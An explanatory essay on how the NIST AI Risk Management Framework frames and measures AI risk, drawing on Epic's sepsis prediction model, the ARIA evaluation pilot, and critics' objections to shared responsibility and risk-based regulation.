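# How the NIST AI Risk Management Framework frames AI risk

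## What the framework is and where it came from

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance on managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 in January 2023 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*. It is meant for organizations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems.

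NIST sets measurement standards and writes technical guidance, but it does not regulate AI. It cannot license a model, inspect a company or fine anyone, and a firm that ignores the AI RMF does not have to explain itself to NIST. When the framework came out, Federal News Network called it "non-binding and not specific to any particular industry".

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress gave NIST's director two years from January 1, 2021, to work with public and private partners on a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI systems, and required periodic updates. Congress wanted standards, guidelines, best practices and methods for building such systems, assessing how trustworthy a system is and reducing its risks, as well as common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness such as explainability. Congress, not NIST, therefore decided that the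 AI RMF would be voluntary and would pair risk with trustworthiness. That pairing probably explains why a document about risk spends so much of its first part on the qualities of a trustworthy system.

### The drafts

NIST began with a public request for information on July 29, 2021. In October it addressed the responses in a draft *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021) and held a first workshop, and in December it released its eight-page *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021). It published two full drafts of the *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2022, the initial draft on March 17 and the second on August 18. It invited public comments on both and held a workshop after each. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, NIST released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, less than four weeks after the date in the Act.

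NIST changed its framing of AI risk considerably between the concept paper and version 1.0. In the concept paper, NIST wrote that anyone tackling catastrophic scenarios should consider the combined risk from unlikely but very damaging effects of AI, and "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". Alignment means getting a system to pursue what people intend. The summary that opens version 1.0 is more general, and says only that AI risks can be long- or short-term, likely or unlikely, systemic or localized, and high or low in impact. Version 1.0 mentions catastrophic risk later, in a passage about when to halt a project.

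NIST also came to treat more characteristics of trustworthy AI as sociotechnical, meaning that they are shaped by people, organizations and social setting as well as by technology. In March 2022, NIST classed accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience as technical characteristics, under the direct control of designers and developers. The other two classes were sociotechnical characteristics, such as privacy and safety, and guiding principles, such as fairness. In version 1.0, NIST dropped the three classes and called every characteristic sociotechnical. If that is right, a developer cannot establish in the laboratory that a system is reliable, because reliability depends partly on where and how people use the system.

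### What counts as an AI system

NIST defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that, given a set of objectives, can generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. It adds that these systems vary in how autonomously they operate. NIST adapted the wording from the international standard ISO/IEC 22989 and a 2019 recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The definition is broad enough to cover spam filters, credit-scoring models and chatbots.

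This definition classifies a system by what it does, regardless of how it was built. NIST's March draft defined AI as "algorithmic processes that learn from data", which would have excluded systems that run on hand-written rules. In August, NIST adopted the OECD wording, with the phrase "human-defined objectives". Version 1.0 shortened this to "objectives", so a system still counts if no person spelled out its goals. The definition's examples don't include generated text and images, but the words "such as" leave room for them. In July 2024, NIST added a separate companion document on generative AI.

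A few other terms recur throughout the framework. An AI actor is a person or organization that plays an active role in an AI system's lifecycle. A developer builds a model or system, and a deployer puts it to a particular use. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, which NIST wants done at every stage.

The text has two parts. In Part 1, NIST explains how to frame AI risk, says who the framework is for and describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Part 2 contains the Core, which divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). It also has a short chapter on adapting the Core to particular settings. Appendices cover the tasks of AI actors and the differences between AI risks and those of ordinary software. NIST also maintains a companion online Playbook of suggested actions for organizations.

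### What NIST borrowed

NIST had written frameworks of this kind before. The Cybersecurity Framework of 2014 was for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks, and the Privacy Framework of 2020 was for organizations that handle personal data. In the concept paper for the AI framework, NIST proposed a core, profiles and implementation tiers, and described this structure as similar to that of the two earlier frameworks. Version 1.0 kept the core and profiles but left out the tiers.

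| | Cybersecurity Framework (2014; version 2.0, 2024) | Privacy Framework (2020) | AI RMF (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Functions in the core | Identify, protect, detect, respond, recover; govern added in 2.0 | Identify, govern, control, communicate, protect | Govern, map, measure, manage |
| Profiles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation tiers | Yes | Yes | No |
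| Whose harm comes first | The organization's | The individual's | No single party's: people, organizations, society and the environment all count |

A core is a catalog of outcomes in three layers. Functions are the broadest headings, categories divide each function into groups of outcomes, and subcategories name single outcomes. NIST insisted in the concept paper that the core is not a checklist of actions, in the AI RMF or in its predecessors. For example, one subcategory under "manage" calls for an organization to tell the relevant AI actors, including affected communities, about incidents and errors, but does not specify how, how quickly or in what detail.

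Profiles adapt the framework's core to a particular setting. NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples, along with uses that cut across sectors, such as large language models. An organization can also write one profile of what it does now and another of what it wants to do, then plan how to close the gap. The Cybersecurity Framework also uses profiles this way, and NIST has drafted a profile of that framework for AI. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft helps organizations choose among subcategories by marking them as high, moderate or foundational priorities.

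The AI RMF's functions draw less on cybersecurity and more on general risk management. The Cybersecurity Framework's five original functions (identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) follow the course of an attack. They fit badly when the harm comes from a system that nobody attacked, such as a hiring tool that keeps rejecting good candidates. In its concept paper, NIST took the purpose of "map" ("to find, recognize, and describe risks") from ISO 31000, the international standard on managing risk of any kind, and cited the same standard for the analysis that belongs under "measure".

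"Govern" covers policies, roles and accountability. NIST originally listed it last of the four functions, to stress that the need for it never ends, and moved it to the front in August 2022. The Privacy Framework already had a Govern function, but the Cybersecurity Framework only added one in version 2.0, a year after the AI RMF. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft guide for NIST, lists Govern first of six functions and wants cybersecurity governance at the center of all risk management.

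### What NIST dropped

The Cybersecurity Framework has four implementation tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive", which an organization can use to rate the rigor of its own risk management. In the concept paper, NIST planned something similar for AI, to help organizations judge whether their processes, engineering tools and expert staff were sufficient. Three months later, NIST left the tiers out of the initial draft and said it might add them later if stakeholders found them helpful. Neither the August draft nor version 1.0 includes them.

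A company can use the AI RMF to compare its present practice with its own target, but the framework offers no common scale on which a customer or an investor could compare two companies. A company that sets itself an easy target will also have little left to do. NIST did not want the framework to serve as a seal of approval. In the March draft, NIST warned against using it to certify an AI system, and in August NIST wrote that it "is not a compliance mechanism".

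### Whose harm counts

The Privacy Framework contributed a change of viewpoint. A cybersecurity team mostly asks what a breach would do to the organization and its services. In the Privacy Framework NIST began with the person behind the data, who may suffer embarrassment, discrimination or loss of money even when no one has broken into anything. The organization feels the damage afterwards, as lost customers or a damaged name. (NIST put out a draft of version 1.1 of that framework in April 2025.)

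The AI RMF covers a much wider range of those AI can harm: individuals, groups, communities, organizations, society, the environment and the planet. NIST also asks organizations to look for both good and bad impacts, since it measures risk by combining an event's likelihood with the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad.

This fits poorly with what the framework took from enterprise risk management, the practice of weighing all of an organization's risks together. That practice exists to protect the organization. In Witte's draft, which applies it to computing, teams record risks in registers that are then used to build a risk profile for the whole enterprise. In the March draft NIST advised organizations to put AI risks through the same process. Chris McClean, commenting on that draft for the consultancy Avanade, wrote that enterprise programs "are designed to identify risks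 (with corresponding impacts) to the enterprise", so a company that enters AI in its existing register will most likely leave out the impacts on people and society. McClean also wrote that a company choosing where to spend its money would tend to protect its own assets and processes before users or the public.

The objection also applies to version 1.0. NIST kept the advice to include AI in enterprise risk management, and the reasons it gives, a more integrated outcome and greater efficiency, are benefits to the organization. A company can still keep a register of harms to outsiders, but enterprise risk management does not lead it to do so.

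NIST justifies creating a new framework, rather than adding to older ones, by pointing to gaps in existing guidance. In an appendix, it argues that guidance from before 2023 could not adequately manage harmful bias or deal with the risks of generative AI. NIST also says this guidance did not fully cover attacks specific to machine learning, such as copying a model through its answers or working out whether a given person's data was used to train it. Nor did it address what happens when an organization trains a system in one domain and uses it in another. NIST attributes these gaps to differences in the technology itself. Training data can go stale or misrepresent the setting in which a system will work, large models can fail in ways that are hard to predict, and testers often cannot tell what to test.

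### The revision under way

NIST calls the AI RMF a living document and promised to formally review it, with input from the AI community, no later than 2028. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST reports this in a notice above the online version of the framework's *Executive Summary* and adds that a revision is in progress. NIST's framework page still listed the revision as in progress in mid-2026, when the newest item on the page was an April concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. By early December 2026 NIST had not published a revised version, and version 1.0 remained current.

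The order does not make clear how deep the cuts will go. Obvious candidates include the line in the appendix on AI actors that lists "experts in the field of diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" among the people who design AI systems. NIST also names the environment and the planet among the things that AI can harm, and counts the environmental impact of computing among the new risks. An editor could cut those lines as references to climate change or leave them alone. The White House's list does not include the definition of risk or NIST's refusal to set an acceptable level of it. The parts of the framing most vulnerable to cuts are the account of who can be harmed and the advice on whom to consult.

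Since September 2026, US agencies have been under orders to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI". NIST has renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence*, though the page still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. In November, NIST (2026) announced a draft on attacks against machine learning as an "SI Report".

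## How the framework defines risk and why it is hard to measure

In the framework's first chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), NIST defines risk as a measure that combines how likely an event is with how large its consequences would be. These consequences, which NIST also calls impacts, can be good, bad or both. A bad impact is a harm, whether to one person or to the planet.

NIST adapted the part of its definition about good and bad impacts from ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That effect can be good or bad, since an organization can exceed its objectives or fall short of them. But the objectives are usually those of the organization managing the risk, so harm to outsiders can be left out, as it can in enterprise risk management. NIST's definition doesn't mention objectives. Under the AI RMF, a hiring tool that turns away qualified disabled applicants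 is therefore a risk even if the employer never suffers for it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines risk more narrowly in Article 3(2), as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, which excludes benefits.

Because this definition counts benefits, taken literally it makes a tool that will very probably save many lives high-risk. NIST avoids this problem by writing "negative risk" when it means danger. It also gives a second definition for harmful events, adapted from a White House circular on federal information systems, in which risk is a function of the size of the harm and its likelihood. This is close to the EU's definition, and reading "risk" this way makes the rest of the framework easier to follow.

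### Combining likelihood and harm

NIST doesn't say which function it means. The simplest choice is to multiply the two terms, which gives the average harm. Suppose one system has a 1 in 10 chance of harming 100 people, and another has a 1 in a million chance of harming 10 million. Both harm 10 people on average, but few people would treat them alike. A company running ten systems of the first kind should expect about one to fail, and it could probably compensate the victims. The second system will almost certainly harm nobody, but if it fails, it will harm 10 million people.

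The two estimates also differ in reliability. A hundred trials will give a fair idea of whether a failure rate is near 1 in 10. A tester needs about three million trials with no failures to be 95% confident that a rate is below 1 in a million. If the true rate is instead 1 in 100,000, the average harm is 100 people rather than 10.

Two companies could therefore follow the AI RMF faithfully and still rank the same risks differently, one by average harm and the other by the worst case. One argument for not prescribing a formula is that lost money, liberty and health have no common unit, and an official formula would make the results look more exact than they are. But choosing a formula involves judging which harms matter most, and NIST leaves that judgment to the organization, as it does risk tolerance (how much risk to bear).

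### Why the model alone is not enough

In the opening summary of *AI RMF 1.0*, NIST calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical in nature" and says their risks and benefits can arise from the technology combined with how people use it.

If NIST is right, nobody can determine the risk by examining the model alone. Two hospitals could run identical software and face different risks, because they treat different patients and their nurses respond differently to alerts. Laboratory tests are still useful, since a model that can't do its task will fail wherever someone installs it, but they can't show how likely or severe harm would be in a particular place.

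A sepsis alert is a good test of this claim because researchers have checked it repeatedly in different hospitals. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US vendor of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

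Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system and got 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

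Much of the gap came from what each side counted. The university explained in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores from after clinicians intervened. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical value. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

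Researchers at Michigan then looked more closely at timing in a study of 77,000 adults, which the university reported in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). According to Becker's Hospital Review, in *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time over a whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% using only predictions from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% using only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's input data encoded "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". If so, the scores rose partly because doctors were already acting, and by then they had less need of an alert.

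Epic had released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which a hospital system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. It scored 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. False alarms remained common. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so one hospital's threshold could be badly wrong for another. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations still used the original version.

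The history mostly supports NIST. The original model used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, yet outside researchers got results from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of that spread comes from differences in method, but even within one comparison across hospitals, which the University of Michigan summarized in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where there were more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A patient's illnesses are arguably a medical fact and not a social one, so the finding about clinicians' suspicion is better evidence, since the model's apparent accuracy there depended on what the staff did.

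### Seven difficulties

NIST lists seven difficulties in measuring AI risk: third-party components, emergent risks, unreliable metrics, the stage of the lifecycle, real-world settings, inscrutability, and the lack of a human baseline. The sepsis alert illustrates all of them except emergent risks.

Third-party components make risk harder to measure because the developer and the deployer may measure it differently, and the developer may not disclose its method. A hospital that bought Epic's model got an accuracy figure with it, but the figure measured something other than what the hospital's doctors wanted to know.

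Reliable metrics are scarce because experts don't agree on how to measure risk or trustworthiness. NIST adds that people can game or oversimplify a metric, and that it may reflect something unrelated to the harm. Billing codes, for example, partly reflect how each department bills. Better definitions don't remove the problem. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model against three established definitions, using 198,494 encounters in one Massachusetts hospital system. The model scored 0.85 under the definition used for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one common in clinical research and 0.94 under the one used for hospital quality reporting. The number of sepsis cases among the same patients ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

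Results can also change with the stage of the lifecycle, because systems adapt and hidden risks can grow. Switching on the sepsis alert, for example, may alter the measurement. Staff who see an alert may order more cultures and antibiotics, and Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if staff ordered both, so an alert could make its own prediction appear correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, which suggests that the effect was small, though all four sites had already been using the old alert.

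NIST treats real-world settings as a separate difficulty because results from a controlled environment may not match the risks that emerge in operation. This is partly why Epic's figures differ from Michigan's. Because hospitals vary, a single outside test isn't enough to measure the risk either.

Inscrutability can come from an opaque system, poor documentation or uncertainty inherent in the system. People usually have the first in mind, as with large neural networks, which are hard to interpret. Simple models can also be hard to check. Epic's original model was a form of logistic regression, a statistical method that weights each input and adds up the results. Outsiders had trouble checking it largely because Epic kept it proprietary.

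When AI assists or replaces people, NIST also wants a human baseline, meaning a measure of how well people do the same job. This is hard to set because AI systems carry out tasks differently from humans. Wong, Otles and colleagues made a practical comparison by counting the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. There were 183, or 7% of all sepsis cases. That number is probably more useful than the area under the curve to a hospital deciding whether to keep the alert, because it estimates what the alert could add to existing care.

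NIST offers less guidance on emergent risks. It advises organizations to identify and track them, consider ways of measuring them and use impact assessments to understand possible harms in context. The sepsis alert is a poor example of emergent risk, because anyone evaluating a diagnostic tool would check first for missed cases and false alarms.

### NIST's own measurements

In 2024 NIST began a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) to improve how people assess these risks. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes the three kinds of test the pilot used. Model testing checks whether a system can do what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make the system fail, and in field testing they use it much as they would in ordinary life. Technical.ly reported that about 20 people would contribute to the effort, none of them full-time.

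*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organizations submitted seven applications. Each was a chatbot that performed one or more of three everyday tasks, which stood in for more serious ones. Discussing a television series without giving away the plot stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. Planning meals around a user's diet represented the risks of personalization, such as harmful bias, and planning a trip represented the risk of confident false statements. In model testing, the meal planner received a fixed script about hamburgers and hot dogs for July 4, with versions for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with celiac disease. Field testers got only a general goal and chatted until they had what they needed.

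Annotators then judged the dialogues, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST scored three of the applications from these responses, using 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. NIST converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk, and combined the answers into one score for each kind of test. The highest of the three test scores became the overall score.

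| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Scores can be compared only within a row because, as NIST (2025) notes, each application had a different task. The trip planner and the TV guide looked safer in model testing than in the other tests, while the meal planner looked riskier. Evaluators therefore can't correct a laboratory result by assuming that real use is worse. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the meal planner's result: users may have missed problems that annotators caught, the model may have coped badly with scripted prompts, or the script may not have resembled real meal planning. They also note that the high score came from a small sample.

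The TV guide's results somewhat support the first explanation. Field testers' answers on whether the application had revealed spoilers gave a score of 0, the lowest possible, while annotators scored violations of its rules in field testing at 3.26. Someone who hasn't seen a series can't always recognize a spoiler. The annotators also couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules in 111 of their 964 risk assessments.

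The pilot provides stronger evidence that the three kinds of test disagree than of how risky any application is. Greenberg and colleagues ruled out ranking the models because they had not yet accounted for uncertainty. The overall score also depends heavily on the decision to use the highest of the three test results. With a plain average, the meal planner would have scored about 4.2 instead of 6.3. The score combines ratings of such things as response quality, unnatural dialogue and rule-breaking. It isn't a risk in the AI RMF's sense because it doesn't combine the likelihood of a harm with its size.

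In August 2026, NIST then published a draft method for organizations to design their own tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments until October 6. A TEVV-Athlon is a set of tests that an organization assembles for a particular purpose. Its "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure.

*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) describes the four stages. An organization states its objectives and organizes the evaluation around them, defines and builds the measurements, applies them, and interprets and questions the results. In the draft, NIST also warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it. NIST recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including real-world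 testing.

This fits the sociotechnical claim well, since a hospital can build its evaluation around its own patients and staff. But two organizations that build different tests can't easily compare results. The draft also brings back the problem with ISO 31000's definition, because an organization that starts from its own objectives will test for harm to outsiders only if avoiding that harm is one of those objectives.

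### Kaminski's objection

Some critics think risk is the wrong frame for AI's harms, however well it is measured. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that lawmakers who choose this frame typically assume that people will adopt the technology despite its harms. They therefore look for ways to fix it, rather than starting from the possibility that it might be better not to use it at all. Risk regulation also works best on harms that people can count. It overlooks other harms, and often the marginalized people who suffer them.

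Kaminski adds that risk regulation can make policy decisions look like technical ones. For example, whoever sets the threshold of a sepsis alert decides how many false alarms are worth one more patient caught in time, even though the threshold looks like an engineering setting. Kaminski suggests that lawmakers also consider conditional licensing, liability and design mandates. The article is mainly about law, and the AI RMF is not a law, but Kaminski uses NIST's standards as the example of enterprise risk management, one type of risk regulation.

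The AI RMF does allow organizations to reject an AI system. In Part 1, NIST makes all AI actors jointly responsible for determining whether AI is "an appropriate or necessary tool" for a given purpose. NIST also wants organizations to safely stop building and using a system that presents unacceptable risk "until risks can be sufficiently managed". However, the word "until" suggests that NIST expects most such projects to resume. The people who decide whether AI is necessary also include those building or selling it, whereas under conditional licensing a regulator would have a say.

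NIST's reply is weaker on harms that are hard to quantify, such as the threats to civil liberties and rights that open the chapter. It accepts qualitative measurement and warns that failure to measure a risk doesn't make that risk either high or low. But it tells organizations to set priorities and assign resources by "assessed risk level", and it doesn't say how to prioritize a harm that has no level because nobody has managed to assess it.

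## Who manages the risk, and at what stage

NIST leaves each organization to rank its own risks, so the ranking depends heavily on who takes part. The framework's second chapter, *Audience* (2023), describes its intended audience with two figures. The first shows the parts of an AI system and the stages of its life cycle, and the second lists the people who work at each stage.

### Dimensions and stages

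NIST adapted the first figure from the OECD's 2022 scheme for classifying AI systems by five dimensions. The application context is the setting a system works in and its purpose there. Data and input are what people feed into the system, and the AI model is what developers build from the data. Task and output cover what the system does, such as ranking job applicants, and what it produces. NIST puts people and planet at the center, representing human rights and the broader well-being of society and the planet.

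The framework arranges the stages of the AI lifecycle in a circle around these dimensions. A team plans and designs a system, collects and processes data, builds a model, verifies and validates it, deploys the system, and operates and monitors it. The application context comes up twice, at planning and in operation, which makes sense because a team first has to predict the setting and later has to work in the real one. NIST wants risk management to begin at the planning stage, presumably because plans are still easy to change then.

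NIST broadened the "economic context" in the OECD's scheme into the application context, which suits a framework meant for any sector. It also gave more prominence to test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which happens at other stages besides "verify and validate".

### Who does what

In an appendix, *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, NIST divides the work into four main groups of tasks, each with its own kind of test, evaluation, verification, and validation (TEVV).

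| Tasks | What the work includes | TEVV at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Setting out the system's purpose, assumptions and requirements; gathering, cleaning and documenting data | Checking the assumptions behind the design, the data and the planned measurements |
| Development | Creating or selecting models, then training, calibrating and testing them | Validating and assessing the model |
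| Deployment | Running a pilot, checking the fit with older systems and with the law, managing changes in the organization | Validating the whole system in place and recalibrating it |
| Operation and monitoring | Running the system and regularly assessing its output and impacts | Tracking incidents and errors, watching for emergent properties, arranging redress |

Other roles span the stages. Domain experts supply knowledge of the field, human factors specialists study how people use the system, and impact assessors examine issues such as harmful bias and liability. Procurement staff buy models and services from outside suppliers. Governance falls to managers, senior leaders and the board, who have final authority. NIST describes them as concerned with "the impact and sustainability of the organization as a whole", which gives them the most reason to put the organization first.

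Verification checks whether a team built its system correctly, and validation checks whether that was the right system to build, as Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters. A sepsis alert that accurately predicts billing codes could pass verification but fail validation. In 2025, NIST published an outline for a standard to help practitioners design their own test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

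In the second figure, NIST separates the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it, and calls this a best practice. It explains in the chapter on the Core that independent review can reduce internal biases and conflicts of interest. A developer with a deadline has a motive to find that the model works. Even an honest developer will tend to test for the failures they thought of while building it and miss the others.

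However, the people who verify a system can work quite closely with those who build it. Under one subcategory of the Core, NIST accepts assessment by "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers", so a colleague from a neighboring team qualifies. Kroll and colleagues argue that a critic also needs access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. In 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold, but their managers launched anyway and the shuttle exploded. NIST doesn't recommend giving verifiers the power to block a release.

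### Two audiences

The framework is written primarily for everyone who performs or manages the design, development, deployment, evaluation and use of AI systems. They also manage the risks. A separate audience, in a category NIST calls "people and planet", informs their work. It includes trade associations, standards bodies, researchers, advocacy and environmental groups, end users, and people a system may affect.

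NIST says this second audience can help others understand context and impacts, supply norms and guidance, "designate boundaries for AI operation", and promote discussion of tradeoffs. Designating boundaries sounds like a power to decide, and a standards body may have something close to that power, but NIST describes no procedure for a patient or a rejected job applicant to use it.

NIST counts affected people as AI actors, which is a little odd. AI actors are supposed to play an active role in the lifecycle, yet NIST notes that affected people "do not necessarily interact with the deployed system". All AI actors are jointly responsible for judging whether AI is the right tool, so a rejected applicant nominally shares that responsibility, even though no part of the Core gives the applicant a decision to make.

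Under the Core, organizations consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so each organization decides whether to consult them. NIST also wants affected people to have a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, but an appeal comes after the system has produced the outcome. Executives are responsible for decisions about the risks of development and deployment.

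NIST lists members of affected communities among the people who design AI systems, and designers can change a system before it is built. But NIST doesn't say who would choose these members or what happens if they object. A voluntary framework can't give outsiders a veto over a company's product, since that would take a law or a contract, but it could have recommended a veto.

### A hospital buys an alert

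Suppose one company trains a general language model. A vendor adapts the model to read nurses' notes and raise an alert when a patient is getting worse, and a hospital buys the product. NIST assigns roles by task, so the vendor is both a deployer of the first company's model and the developer of the product that the hospital deploys.

| Party | Tasks | What it can't easily see |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Collecting data for the general model, training and testing it | Which hospitals use the model, and for which patients |
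| Vendor | Designing the alert, adapting the model, testing the product | The data behind the general model; how each hospital's staff respond to alerts |
| Hospital | Procurement, deployment, operation, monitoring, governance | How the two companies tested their work; when the underlying model changes |
| Patients | None | Whether an alert played any part in their care |

NIST acknowledges that those in charge of one part "often do not have full visibility or control over other parts". Suppose the model company updates its model, and the alert starts to miss patients whose nurses write in abbreviations. The hospital sees more emergencies on the ward but doesn't know about the update, and the model company can't see the effect on patients. The vendor is best placed to connect the emergencies to the update, provided that the model company announces the change and the hospital shares its results.

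Under the Core, the hospital should monitor pre-trained models as part of regular maintenance, have a fallback in case a high-risk outside system fails, and make someone responsible for switching off a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use. The hospital needs the two companies' cooperation to monitor the model itself, but it can switch off the alert largely without their help. Switching it off is therefore probably the hospital's most dependable protection, as long as somebody notices the missed patients.

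NIST also wants organizations to document the residual risk to "downstream acquirers" and end users, meaning the risk that remains after they have tried to reduce it. In this example, the acquirer is the hospital and the end users are its nurses. The patients are in neither group, although they bear most of the harm if the alert fails.

### What the documentation draft would pass on

Better documentation could fill some of these gaps. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft that NIST released in July, proposes standard forms for describing models and datasets to the public. NIST plans to give the final version to a standards organization as the basis for a voluntary standard, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST accepted comments until September 16 for a revision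 that it said might be the last.

The basic form for a model has eight fields, and only the one identifying the model is required. A description of governance practices is recommended. The other six, including intended use, training and evaluation, are optional. A company could therefore meet the basic form's requirements while telling the vendor and the hospital almost nothing about risk.

The draft also contains a more detailed default version, which recommends that developers describe intended uses, evaluation results and how they monitor the model. Much of what the hospital needs comes with conditions:

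- Known limitations are recommended if people would likely try to use the model for something it is technically ill suited to.
- Incident reports are recommended if the model was in use before the company published that version of the document.
- A list of changes made after deployment is optional, so the update in the example might never appear.
- An analysis of risks and impacts is recommended only if someone has already publicly traced harm to this model or a similar one. (For datasets, the same condition makes the analysis required.)

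The last condition seems backwards for a buyer. It makes the analysis optional for a new kind of model with no public record of harm, which is when the hospital has the least information.

A larger gap is that the forms cover only datasets and models, and Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters. The alert's threshold, its link to the patient records and the screen that nurses see all belong to the wider system, which has no form. NIST left whole systems for later because it considers documentation practices at that level less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, had asked for clearer guidance on systems in its comments on an earlier outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

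The hospital has other sources besides public documents. Amironesei and Dunietz expect companies to tell customers more than they tell the public, and a large hospital group can ask for test results in its contract. A small clinic probably has less bargaining power, so the public form matters more to it. Information would also flow mainly from developers to hospitals. Developers can list a contact for feedback and publish reports on how a model performs after deployment, but the draft has no form for hospitals to report what they have seen to developers.

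### Shared responsibility and its critics

NIST says that successful risk management depends on "a sense of collective responsibility among AI actors". One objection is that sharing responsibility this widely can leave nobody accountable. Kroll and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, in which a system is so complex that nobody can say whose job it was to prevent a failure. People then tend to blame whoever was closest to the failure. After an Uber automated car killed a cyclist in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognize the cyclist. In the hospital, people might blame the nurse who dismissed an alert after a week of false alarms.

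The best reply, from the same paper, is that organizations that run dangerous technology with few accidents tend to spread responsibility for safety widely while making clear who is accountable for each decision. In the Core, NIST similarly asks organizations to document roles and lines of communication and to hold executives responsible for decisions about risk. This is a good answer within one organization, but the model company, the vendor and the hospital have no common executive, and NIST offers only general advice to have policies for third-party risks. The three would have to settle in their contracts who monitors which risks.

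A framework could be more specific about who acts. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* describes a database of 2,206 measures against AI risk, drawn from 47 frameworks published between 2018 and 2026. Researchers used a language model to classify each measure by lifecycle stage and by the actor who would carry it out, and checked its work against human reviewers. The project's forerunner, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), covered 831 measures from 13 frameworks. Because the researchers assigned the actors, the newer database doesn't show that the original frameworks clearly specified who should act. It also records what people have proposed, which may differ from what organizations do or what works.

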